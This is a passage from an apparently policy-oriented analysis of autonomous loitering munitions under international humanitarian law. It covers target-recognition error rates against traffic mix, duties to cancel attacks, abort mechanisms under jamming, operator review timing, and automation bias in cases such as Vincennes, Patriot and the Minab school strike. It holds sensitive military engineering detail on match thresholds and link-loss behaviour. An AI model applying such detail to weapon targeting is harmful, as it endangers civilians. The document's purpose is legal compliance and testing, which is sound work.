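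Bruun and colleagues found that the law contains no measurable standard of accuracy for telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, and that states and experts had proposed phrases such as "sufficiently certain". But someone has to set the match score at which a munition strikes rather than holds fire. If the programmers receive only such a phrase, they will end up choosing the score themselves. It would be better for the commander, with legal advice, to set a figure for each kind of mission and explain it.

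### Why an error rate is not a level of certainty

Testing a munition's error rate does not show whether it meets the required certainty. The error rate measures how often the software misclassifies a given kind of vehicle, while the legal standard concerns the probability that the vehicle it has selected is a lawful target, which also depends on what else is on the road.

A munition less accurate than the one in the earlier calculations might correctly match 95 percent of the air-defence vehicles it examines and wrongly match 1 percent of the lorries. If the square contains 10 air-defence vehicles and 200 lorries, and the munition examines each once, it will produce on average 9.5 correct matches and 2 false ones, so about 83 percent of its matches are correct. If there are only 2 air-defence vehicles and the same number of lorries, it will produce on average 1.9 correct matches and still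 2 false ones, so about 49 percent are correct.

| Air-defence vehicles | Lorries | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 10 | 200 | 9.5 | 2 | 83% |
| 2 | 200 | 1.9 | 2 | 49% |
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

These are averages over many searches of the same kind, and the software is the same in every row. The average match would meet Norway's standard with 10 air-defence vehicles among 200 lorries, but would fall just short with 2.

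The odds that a match is correct equal the detection rate divided by the false-match rate, which is 95 here, multiplied by the number of hostile vehicles per civilian one. With 2 hostile vehicles and 200 civilian lorries, the odds are 95 × 2/200, or 0.95 to 1. With 190 lorries, they would be even.

A tested error rate can therefore meet a legal threshold only for a stated mix of objects. Knowing that the munition is "99 percent accurate" on lorries is of little use in judging the next strike without also knowing how many lorries and how many targets it will encounter.

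Match scores have the same weakness. Suppose engineers test the software on equal numbers of air-defence vehicles and lorries, and find that 90 percent of the objects with a certain high score are air-defence vehicles. On a road with a hundred lorries for every air-defence vehicle, the operator would see the same score, but only about 8 percent of the objects with that score would be air-defence vehicles, even if every vehicle looked just as it did in the tests.

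In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former legal adviser at the US State Department, poses a similar hypothetical. A munition identifies armoured vehicles with 99 percent accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. By the arithmetic above, if the area contained one armoured vehicle and ten buses, a match would be about as likely to be a bus as an armoured vehicle.

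Trumbull would send the munition out at night and program it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are parked. Neither measure changes the error rate, but keeping away from schools reduces the number of buses the munition examines, so a larger share of its matches will be correct. Flying at night mainly ensures that any bus it hits is empty. That could save many children, but an empty school bus is still a civilian object, so flying at night reduces the harm from a mistake more than it improves verification.

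### Requirements for the munition and its crew

The target profile needs limits specific to the place where the munition will be used. Engineers should test it against the civilian vehicles that use the roads there, including any that look like the target, such as lorries carrying pipes or cranes. If a common local vehicle triggers too many matches, the force must narrow the profile or not use the munition there. Engineers can also check whether the software relies on proxy features by testing it on photographs of launchers in a car park and lorries under camouflage nets. If it matches the lorries but not the launchers, it has learned to recognise the nets.

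The match threshold should depend on where the munition is used. If a commander wants 95 percent of matches to be correct and the munition detects 95 percent of targets, it can wrongly match at most 1 lorry in 400 when there are 10 air-defence vehicles and 200 lorries. With 2 air-defence vehicles and the same 200 lorries, the limit is 1 in 2,000. The crew could approach such a limit by requiring a higher match score, but the munition would then miss more real targets. In the case with 2 vehicles, for example, a threshold at which the munition detected only 80 percent of targets but wrongly matched 1 lorry in 1,000 would raise the share of correct matches from 49 to 89 percent. The planning software should prevent the crew from arming the munition until they have entered an estimate of the traffic, and it should use the pessimistic end of that estimate.

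**Age of intelligence.** The British manual tells forces to review target lists constantly, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation using it moves elsewhere. Counts of targets and civilian vehicles in a munition's search area can also go out of date. If the crew counted 10 air-defence vehicles at dawn and 8 have since driven away, the share of correct matches has fallen from 83 to 49 percent without any fault in the munition. If all 10 have left, every match will be false. Planners should therefore base the maximum age of a count on evidence of how quickly vehicles enter and leave the area. That limit also has to cover the flight, since a count made ten minutes before launch is more than two hours old by the end of a two-hour search.

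**Lost tracks.** Norway's manual requires attackers to identify a person again if they lose sight of them or become unsure where they are. An equivalent rule for the munition might be that, if it loses a vehicle for more than one second, it must treat whatever it sees next as a new object. Testers could drive an air-defence vehicle behind a building, have a lorry come out on the other side, and fail the munition if it continues its dive onto the lorry.

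A new match shows only that the object belongs to the right category. That may be enough if any air-defence vehicle in the area would be a lawful target. But if an operator approved one particular vehicle because no civilians were near it, a second air-defence vehicle that emerges from behind the building is a different target in different surroundings. The munition would have to refer the second vehicle to the operator or break off the attack.

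### What evidence would settle the dispute

Field trials could resolve the factual part of the disagreement. A force could use inert munitions to run the same search many times over instrumented roads with a realistic mix of vehicles. In some runs, the crew would do all its checking before launch and the munition would strike the first vehicle that matched. In others, the munition would make further checks on the vehicle, or a person would look at the vehicle before impact. The trials should record wrong strikes, missed targets and the time each method takes.

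If checking before launch worked as well as the other methods at sea or in an empty desert, Sari's objection would matter little in practice there. If it led to many more wrong strikes on shared roads, a crew could hardly claim to have done everything feasible at activation. Similar trials could show whether the software or an operator verifies better in the few seconds available, which would help determine when Sari's reading requires a person.

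Trials cannot settle whether the law requires people to make the judgement even where machines perform better. Bruun and colleagues found states divided on whether the present limits on relying on machines are technical or legal. Better software can remove technical limits, but changing legal ones would take a treaty, a court ruling or a consistent practice that states accept as binding.

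## The duty to cancel or suspend an attack, and the ability to interrupt a weapon

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful. This can happen even after a crew has carefully verified the target. Before the munition hits, the crew may learn that the vehicle they targeted is a crane lorry, or a bus may pull up beside it.

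For an engineer, cancelling and suspending an attack are different functions. Cancelling means giving up the strike, while suspending means holding off until someone knows more. A loitering munition allows both, because it can climb away and circle again while its fuel or battery lasts. An ordinary artillery shell allows neither, and many missiles allow at best cancelling, by steering into empty ground or exploding early.

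### What the duty requires of people who cannot see or stop

The words "if it becomes apparent" make the duty depend on the attacker learning of a reason to stop. On a narrow reading, the clause binds only people who learn of it while they can still act. A gun crew that hears about a bus in the target area after firing does not breach the duty, because it can no longer stop the shell. On a wider reading, attackers must also keep the means to find out and to stop, since a force could otherwise escape the duty by not looking.

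States disagree on whether the duty of precaution requires human involvement in real time while a weapon applies force. Bruun and colleagues found in a 2023 SIPRI report that a number of states think it does, especially because of the clause on cancelling or suspending an attack. Germany argues that precautions do not "necessarily" require human intervention. It can be enough, according to Germany, that users have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon, once activated, will act foreseeably and in line with the law, the rules of engagement and their own intentions. Germany adds that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself.

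Supporters of the wider reading can cite the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which says attackers should use "even greater caution" when distance or darkness keeps them from seeing the objective directly. But that passage is about the growing range of weapons, particularly on land, and it recommends more care in using them without suggesting that they are unlawful. Long before 1977, armies were firing shells that nobody could call back, so the clause can hardly require every weapon to be recallable.

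The narrow reading is also odd, because a force could reduce its obligations by switching off a working video link. The duties of constant care and verification weigh against this, since both require attackers to look when feasible. A force may therefore use a weapon it cannot recall, but it needs a good reason to give up an existing means of observing and stopping an attack.

The word "feasible" appears in the ICRC's version of the customary rule but not in the treaty clause. It could matter when stopping an attack is possible but has drawbacks, for example because a radio command would reveal the crew's position. A commander relying on the customary wording could argue that sending the command was not feasible. That argument would be hard to win if the commander knew that the munition was diving at a bus, because the basic rule of distinction has no feasibility exception.

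States also disagree about when an attack begins. The United States has said that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. According to SIPRI, the earliest plausible moment is when the activated weapon starts comparing sensor data with its target profile, and the latest is when it applies force. If an attack begins only when force is applied, the munition could circle for ninety minutes before there was any attack to suspend. The disagreement matters less for Article 57(2)(b) than for other rules, because people can cancel an attack that has not started, as a pilot does by turning back before dropping a bomb.

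### Weapon choice as a precaution

The ICRC derives much of what the wider reading would require from a different duty, the duty to take feasible precautions in choosing means and methods of attack. It argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself excuse the loss of a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. On this view, if a weapon selects and strikes targets too fast for anyone to intervene, its user cannot rely on that speed alone to argue that intervention was not feasible. If the force could feasibly have used a weapon that let a person intervene before the strike, and this would have reduced the harm to civilians, the law may require it to choose that weapon. The ICRC reasons the same way about weapons that make it impossible to warn civilians.

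This argument is stronger than the one from Article 57(2)(b), because people who accept the narrow reading still have to choose their weapons with care before launch. ICRC (2026) also applies it to a choice between two autonomous weapons, where the attacker may have to choose the one that allows rapid intervention and deactivation. On this view, a built-in safeguard such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not fulfil the duty by itself.

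The ICRC is right to write "may require". A ship's crew facing an incoming missile probably has no slower gun that would save the ship, so it gives up no feasible precaution by using a fast one. The duty is also to minimise civilian harm, and recalling a weapon is only one way to do that. If a recallable munition wrongly dives at civilian vehicles twice as often as a non-recallable one with the same warhead, its operator must stop more than half of those dives for it to be the safer choice.

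A harder case is a force that has bought only weapons it cannot recall. It can truthfully say that it had nothing else available at the time of the attack, and Quéguiner notes that the law does not oblige any party to own sophisticated equipment. At the 2022 workshop that Bruun and colleagues describe, some participants argued that states developing autonomous weapons must preserve the user's ability to cancel or suspend an attack, but others disagreed. Whichever side is right, a state could avoid the problem by requiring this ability in its purchase contracts.

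### Four ways to stop a strike

An operator can send an abort command over a data link. This depends on the operator having the understanding, time and working controls that the ICRC lists as conditions for supervision. Only this method, of the four, can use information from outside the munition, such as a phone call reporting that families are leaving a village along the road in the search area.

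The munition can also abort automatically when a condition fails, for example if its match score drops during the dive, it loses track of the vehicle, or its camera detects people nearby. The Hague convention of 1907 has a simple rule of this kind for anchored sea mines, which must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings. A bus full of people is much harder for a mechanism to detect than a loose mooring, and an automatic abort doesn't protect against dangers that its designers didn't include among its conditions.

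Time and area limits bar the munition from striking after a set time or outside a set area, but they do not prevent a wrong strike within those limits.

Self-deactivation makes the weapon harmless, for example by destroying it or disabling its fuse. For weapons that nobody can stop, the ICRC also wants a backup that disables them once they no longer serve the purpose they were launched for. If the fuse needs electricity, a battery that runs flat can be the backup. These devices mainly protect people who come across the munition afterwards, and they sometimes fail, as they have in mines.

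| Way of stopping | What it depends on | Effect of a jammed link |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's abort | Picture from the munition, command path back, and a person with time to decide | Fails, or arrives too late |
| Automatic abort | Sensors that can detect the condition, and designers who foresaw it | Still works |
| Time and area limits | Clock and position | Still work, though jammed satellite navigation can blur the boundary |
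| Self-deactivation | Fuse, timer or battery | Still works, unless it needs a command |

The methods that still work under jamming all implement decisions that people made before launch, so once the link is lost, nobody can act on new information.

### What the munition does when the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance whether a weapon that loses its link will stop or continue. If it stops by default, it will not strike without supervision, but an enemy could protect an air-defence vehicle by parking a jammer next to it. Stopping can also be dangerous. A munition that destroys itself above a village scatters fragments over the houses, and a defensive gun that stops firing may let a missile reach the ship. If the weapon continues by default, it stays useful under jamming, but the enemy can end human supervision at any time by cutting the link.

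In Ukraine, jamming has pushed forces towards weapons that can continue an attack after losing contact with their operators. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that pilots there still fly their drones by hand, but neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. In *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (24 Канал, 2026), an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment describes growing use of drones that can finish a mission after Russian jamming has cut off the operator. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (LB.ua, 2026) also reports that the use of AI-guided drones is growing and that jamming may be losing its effect.

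The kind of drone Valle describes is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition if the pilot has already picked the target. Unlike the crew of the loitering munition, the pilot has also looked at the target shortly before impact. But once the link is lost, the pilot can no longer call off the strike if a civilian walks up to the target in the last few seconds.

*Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026) describes a Molniya strike drone that hit a Ukrainian facility and turned out to have a camera and a computer but not the usual antenna for operator control. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, took this as a sign that navigation, target acquisition and attack will become fully autonomous. If the drone had no receiver at all, nobody could have aborted the strike after launch. But one wreck is not enough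 to tell whether the drone searched for a target or flew to a place someone had chosen beforehand.

These accounts are good evidence of why forces want weapons that keep operating without a link, but they don't establish how safe that is because none gives a rate of wrong strikes after the link failed.

A force facing jamming may still have weapons it can interrupt. Fibre-optic drones, for example, keep their link as far as the cable reaches. Under the ICRC's argument about weapon choice, a force that had both these drones and weapons it could not stop once jammed would have to explain why it sent a weapon it could not stop into a street with civilians.

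The default can also differ between parts of the flight. If the invented munition loses its link while searching, it could fly to a holding area over empty ground and circle there until the link returns or its time runs out. If it is diving at a vehicle the operator has approved, it could continue as long as it is still tracking that vehicle. It could break off any other dive. A jammer could still protect most targets under this arrangement, so a commander might want to relax it over open sea where no civilian ships are within reach.

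### Twelve seconds

Suppose the crew's link is working and the munition dives as soon as it finds a match. Unless the operator stops it, it hits the vehicle 12 seconds after the match. The picture takes 1 second to reach the operator, and a command takes 1 second to travel back. The operator needs 6 seconds to look at the picture and decide.

For a single strike, 2 + 6 = 8 seconds, so an abort command arrives 4 seconds before impact. If two munitions find matches at the same moment, the operator can start on the second picture only after finishing with the first:

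| Seconds after the matches | First vehicle | Second vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Picture arrives | 1 | 1 |
| Operator starts looking | 1 | 7 |
| Operator decides | 7 | 13 |
| Command reaches the munition | 8 | 14 |
| Impact without an abort | 12 | 12 |

The second command arrives two seconds after the explosion. Only the first strike had a supervisor who could stop it, although an organisation chart would show a human on the loop for both.

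The operator has less time to stop even a single strike than it seems, because a diving munition needs time to turn away. If turning away takes 3 seconds, the command must arrive within 9 seconds of the match. With a total delay of 2 seconds, it arrives after 8 seconds, leaving one second to spare. If jamming slows the link without cutting it and the total delay grows to 4 seconds, the command arrives after 10 seconds, too late to stop the strike.

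Review times also vary. If they average 6 seconds and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, about a quarter of the reviews will take longer than the 7 seconds available. A system designed around the average would therefore fail often. There is also a good deal of experimental evidence on the separate question of whether operators reach the right decision in the time they have.

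With these figures, one operator can handle two matches only if they come at least 5 seconds apart. If 5 munitions each find one match at a random moment during a two-hour search, the chance that any two matches come less than 5 seconds apart is about 1 percent, rising to about 23 percent with 20 munitions. Real matches would cluster more than this, because military vehicles often travel in groups and several munitions may detect the same convoy at once.

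The force could assign more operators, change the munitions so that each one circles for another 30 seconds before diving, or let only one munition dive at a time while the others wait until the operator is free. With the last two options, the force loses some targets during the delay, since a vehicle may drive under a bridge. If the enemy is shooting at friendly troops, some of those troops may also die because of the delay.

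### Turning the duty into requirements

A specification for the invented munition might contain these three sentences:

- If the operator sends an abort command at least 5 seconds before impact, the munition shall miss the vehicle by at least 100 metres in 99 of 100 dives.
- If the munition receives no signal from the control station for one second, it shall break off any dive at a vehicle that the operator has not approved.
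- One operator shall supervise no more munitions than the number at which that operator completes 95 of 100 reviews in time.

To test abort commands, testers would fly inert munitions at vehicles on an instrumented range, with the link delay and jamming the force expects. They would send the command at different moments and record when the munition received it, when it began to turn and where it came down. The timing matters more than the overall success rate, because a munition that always responds to a command sent 10 seconds before impact may never respond to one sent 3 seconds before. The trials would show the latest moment at which an abort command still works, and the control station could then display it to the operator. The force would still have to choose how much jamming to test against. The 100 metres may also be too little if there is a school 150 metres away.

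Testers should cut the two directions of the link separately, because an operator who loses only the picture can still send an abort, while losing only the command path leaves the operator watching a strike that nobody can stop. A frozen picture is worse than none, because the operator may go on trusting it, so each frame needs a time stamp. The control station should also stop sending its regular signal when the pictures stop arriving, so that the munition treats either failure as a lost link.

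The munition cannot avoid the vehicle if the link fails in the last four seconds of the dive, because it needs one second to register the loss and three to turn away. Shortening the one-second wait would reduce this window slightly but not eliminate it, and the munition would abandon more lawful strikes because of brief interruptions. The force has to decide how many abandoned strikes it will accept. It must also protect the abort command with a code so that the enemy cannot send it.

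**Munitions per operator.** To find how many munitions one operator can oversee, testers would add munitions in a simulator until fewer than 95 percent of reviews were done in time. The trials should include convoys that trigger several munitions at once, as well as single vehicles. The formula that Boulanin and colleagues borrowed for crew size counts vehicles and payloads, so it gives the same answer whether munitions find one target an hour or ten in a minute. A limit from the trials would depend on the traffic simulated, and planners would have to lower it for busier roads.

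None of these tests covers the case where someone outside the crew learns that the strike would be unlawful. In an exercise, examiners could plant a report at headquarters that a column of refugees has entered the search area, and time how long the munitions take to stop. If the report takes four minutes to reach the operator, making the link one second faster will make little difference.

UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, has published scenarios that a force could use to try out such requirements. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* describes a collection of 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, each with a list of legal questions. The collection, *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), lists examining technical requirements as one of its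 uses. The scenarios don't include legal answers, so a force's own lawyers would have to decide in which scenarios the munition should stop before engineers could assess the test results.

Persi Paoli and colleagues also report that states may not be ready to agree on one reading of the law but are significantly interested in concrete measures for complying with it. States on both sides of the dispute over Article 57(2)(b) could adopt the three sentences above, though they might still treat them differently under pressure. UNIDIR's *The interpretation and application of international humanitarian law* found that published views on protective measures often leave unclear whether the measures follow from a legal rule.

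When a commander's link to a munition is jammed, it matters whether the law or only national policy requires that the munition can be recalled. A senior officer can waive a national policy for an urgent mission, but if the law requires the ability to recall wherever it is feasible, the officer first has to show that no recallable weapon could have done the job and that waiting for the link to return was not realistic.

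## Whether human supervisors catch machine errors

A working abort command helps only if the operator notices that the munition is diving at the wrong vehicle. All three views of the law rely on people to catch mistakes, either before launch or during the attack.

People can supervise a machine badly in two opposite ways. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make a person doubt it. The person may act on wrong advice or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the person's own judgement.

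### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The cruiser's captain decided to fire about seven minutes after the ship detected the airliner. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

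The crew labelled the aircraft an F-14 fighter after picking up one identification signal of a type that Iranian F-14s used. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the equipment kept interrogating the airfield until someone adjusted it by hand. A sailor then began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his console showed it climbing. Two medical officers attributed this to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure an attack is coming rejects data that do not fit.

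The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without looking at his own console, which also showed the aircraft climbing. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and that the data meant nothing to him. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude in real time. He had known of the aircraft for about four minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision.

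The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General Crist, who headed the regional command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude alone had been decisive, but still recommended showing it on the large screens. Both concluded that the captain had acted reasonably, and Crowe mainly blamed Iran. Because both men were the captain's superiors, their conclusions are weaker evidence than the data tapes.

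Some later accounts treat the case as plain algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The 1988 inquiry contradicts them. Crowe noted that Aegis could not identify aircraft types and left that to the crew. Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but neither the adviser nor the captain checked the figure. A specification that only requires correct data to be available on a console would not have helped.

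### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires at aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, software errors led Patriot units to shoot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The US Army Research Laboratory reported that these friendly-fire incidents made up two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 percent.

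The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but the units faced nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low rate of false alarms could produce as many false targets as real ones. Crews also had little to check the software against, because the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly and the links to other radars were weak.

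The software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

After that accident, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby to allow a second check before any launch. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor found no missile, and its seeker detected the F-18 instead.

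Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, thought the accidents were predictable. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he had warned against careless use of the automatic mode. When an army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, Hawley objected that the board was judging in hindsight. In his view, the crews had done what the army trained them to do, and an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more weight on procurement and traces the software failure to a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software.

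These explanations are compatible. Hawley also complains that the automatic mode gave operators few points where they could influence an engagement, and designers set those points years before a crew operates the system. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* defines effective control of Patriot as crews, not the automated system, deciding when to shoot. By that definition, the units had lost control even though each had a human on the loop.

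Staying attentive was also a problem. The general who asked for a review of the accidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone to stay highly alert for long periods when nothing happens.

### Experiments on people who receive AI advice

Accidents show how supervision can fail, but not how often it does. To estimate the rate, researchers have given people advice that is sometimes wrong and counted how many follow the wrong advice.

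In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which the experimenters attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People switched more often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively. Those who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, which is called automation bias, while those who knew more judged it better.

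In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials and the public in 9.0 percent, including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3), after adjusting for differences between the groups.

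Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the gap, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but it is hard to adjust fully for such a large difference.

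The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent of trials) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6 percent). The matched public hardly distinguished between the two. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible in general, but it did not help the cadets here, because the experimenters had made both kinds of adviser wrong equally often. Operators may likewise question a munition's software less if a commander tells them it has passed its trials.

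The experiment probably understates the bias that a good system would produce, because half of the advice was wrong and participants had reason to be wary. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators of more accurate software may therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

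The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of trials in both groups. That figure is not very informative, because it counts every trial in which a participant did not switch after correct advice, apparently including those where the participant's first answer was already right.

Cadets are officers in training, and none of the experiments discussed here tested serving operators on their own equipment. Civilian evidence suggests that this matters. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which the workers had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work. This is somewhat encouraging for armed forces,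 but Patriot's crews also had a stake in the result and were doing their own job.

Time pressure may affect how far people follow wrong advice more than how often they follow it. In an experiment on reading tissue samples, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that a time limit did not make automation bias more frequent. But participants under the limit moved their estimates closer to the AI's, so its errors did more damage. A targeting operator usually has to approve or reject rather than give an estimate, so the result may not carry over directly.

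Explaining the AI's advice does not reliably prevent misplaced trust. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase it, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that work best make people check the output for themselves. By contrast, a munition that displays "launch tubes detected, 96 percent" may persuade an operator who would have doubted the image alone.

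### The Responsibility Quantification model

Even an unbiased operator can contribute very little. If the software recognises vehicles much better than the operator can from a blurred picture, it makes sense for the operator to agree with it nearly every time, and the strikes would then be almost the same without an operator.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. Their measure is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when someone already knows the machine's output:

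Human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the machine's classification of an object, Z is whether the weapon strikes it, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. The human share is 0 percent if an observer could predict every strike from the classifications, leaving no uncertainty, and 100 percent if the classifications don't help predict the strikes at all.

Suppose the software classifies half of all vehicles as targets, and the operator reverses the same proportion of its "target" and "not a target" verdicts. The uncertainty about whether a given vehicle will be struck is then 1 bit, and the human share depends only on how often the operator reverses the software:

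| Verdicts the operator reverses | Uncertainty left, in bits | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 47% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 100% |

The model measures how much an operator influences the outcome, not whether that influence improves it. An operator who always agrees with the software has no influence, however attentive, while the operator in the last row, who might as well be tossing a coin, gets the highest possible share. An operator who reverses 1 verdict in 100 might be catching every mistake the software makes or overturning a correct verdict each time, and the share would be 8 percent in both cases. When the software is rarely wrong, a low share therefore doesn't prove that a supervisor is useless.

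Douer and Meyer apply the model to a simplified weapon whose operator is rational, knows how good the machine is and has separate information about the target. The human share falls below 20 percent when the machine distinguishes targets more than twice as well as the operator, and is close to zero when it does so three times as well. If time is ignored, the result is the same whether the operator has to approve each strike or can only veto it. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

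That is a good argument against treating an approval button as evidence of control, but it does not show that people contribute nothing on a real battlefield. The model assumes stable conditions, whereas a munition may encounter vehicles and camouflage that were missing from its tests. Douer and Meyer also predict that future weapons will almost certainly outperform people at telling combatants from civilians, but they offer no evidence.

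*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students sorted rectangles by height, as if inspecting factory goods, helped by a red or green signal from a classifier. For half of them, the heights of the two kinds of rectangle overlapped so much that ideal judgement without the signal would have been right about 69 percent of the time. The better of the two classifiers was right 87 percent of the time.

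Students with the hard task and the good classifier should almost always have followed the classifier, which would have given them a share of 12 percent. Their measured share was 46 percent, and they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the signal. In the other three combinations of task and classifier, the measured share was within 13 percentage points of the prediction.

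These students interfered too much, which is the opposite of automation bias. A rule that made operators reverse some minimum share of the software's decisions would encourage such interference. An operator with a worse view than the machine can improve its decisions only with information the machine lacks, such as what a patrol reported from the road an hour ago.

### The strike on the school in Minab

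On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, an air strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Focus, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that at least 123 children were killed. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime.

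In this case, American forces were using decision-support software, not an autonomous weapon. The software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence and helps staff find and process targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which is plausible but is his opinion rather than a finding.

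The most detailed allegations come from American press reports of 19 September about the Pentagon's internal investigation, which the Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026) summarised in *五角大楼调查人员*. According to the officials they quote, American intelligence had listed the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

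In March the Pentagon opened an investigation into the school strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had put off a related intelligence review. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that members of Congress called on the Pentagon in July to publish its findings. In late October the findings were still unpublished and the role of AI was unresolved.

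If the press reports are right, the strike is weak evidence of automation bias in the narrow sense. Old intelligence could have misled the staff even without software, and nobody outside the investigation knows what the people who approved the strike saw. The reports are better evidence that some of the staff and the software's maker had different ideas of what it was for. Those staff expected it to find stale data, but its maker says it was never meant to do that. A reviewer who checked the target only against the same database would have found nothing wrong, while checking a recent satellite image might have saved the school.

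### Requirements for supervision

The reviewer needs at least one source of evidence that does not share the software's likely mistakes. For the loitering munition, that could be the live picture without the software's labels, a second sensor or a recent report from the ground. For a building, it could be an image taken since the last change in the intelligence file. The display should show the age of each item, and the procedure should name the person who checks it. Designers can make sure that the operator uses the evidence by having the control station hide the software's assessment until the operator records his or her own.

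When testers mix wrong targets in among correct ones to see whether operators catch them, most of the wrong ones should come from the software's own past mistakes. An operator who easily rejects a bright red milk lorry may still wrongly accept a lorry under a camouflage net, which is the kind of mistake the software is likely to make.

Testers should also avoid planting too many errors. On a quiet road with 10 air-defence vehicles and 20 lorries, the software described earlier would get roughly 1 match in 50 wrong. If half of the matches in a test are wrong, operators will look much harder than they would on that road.

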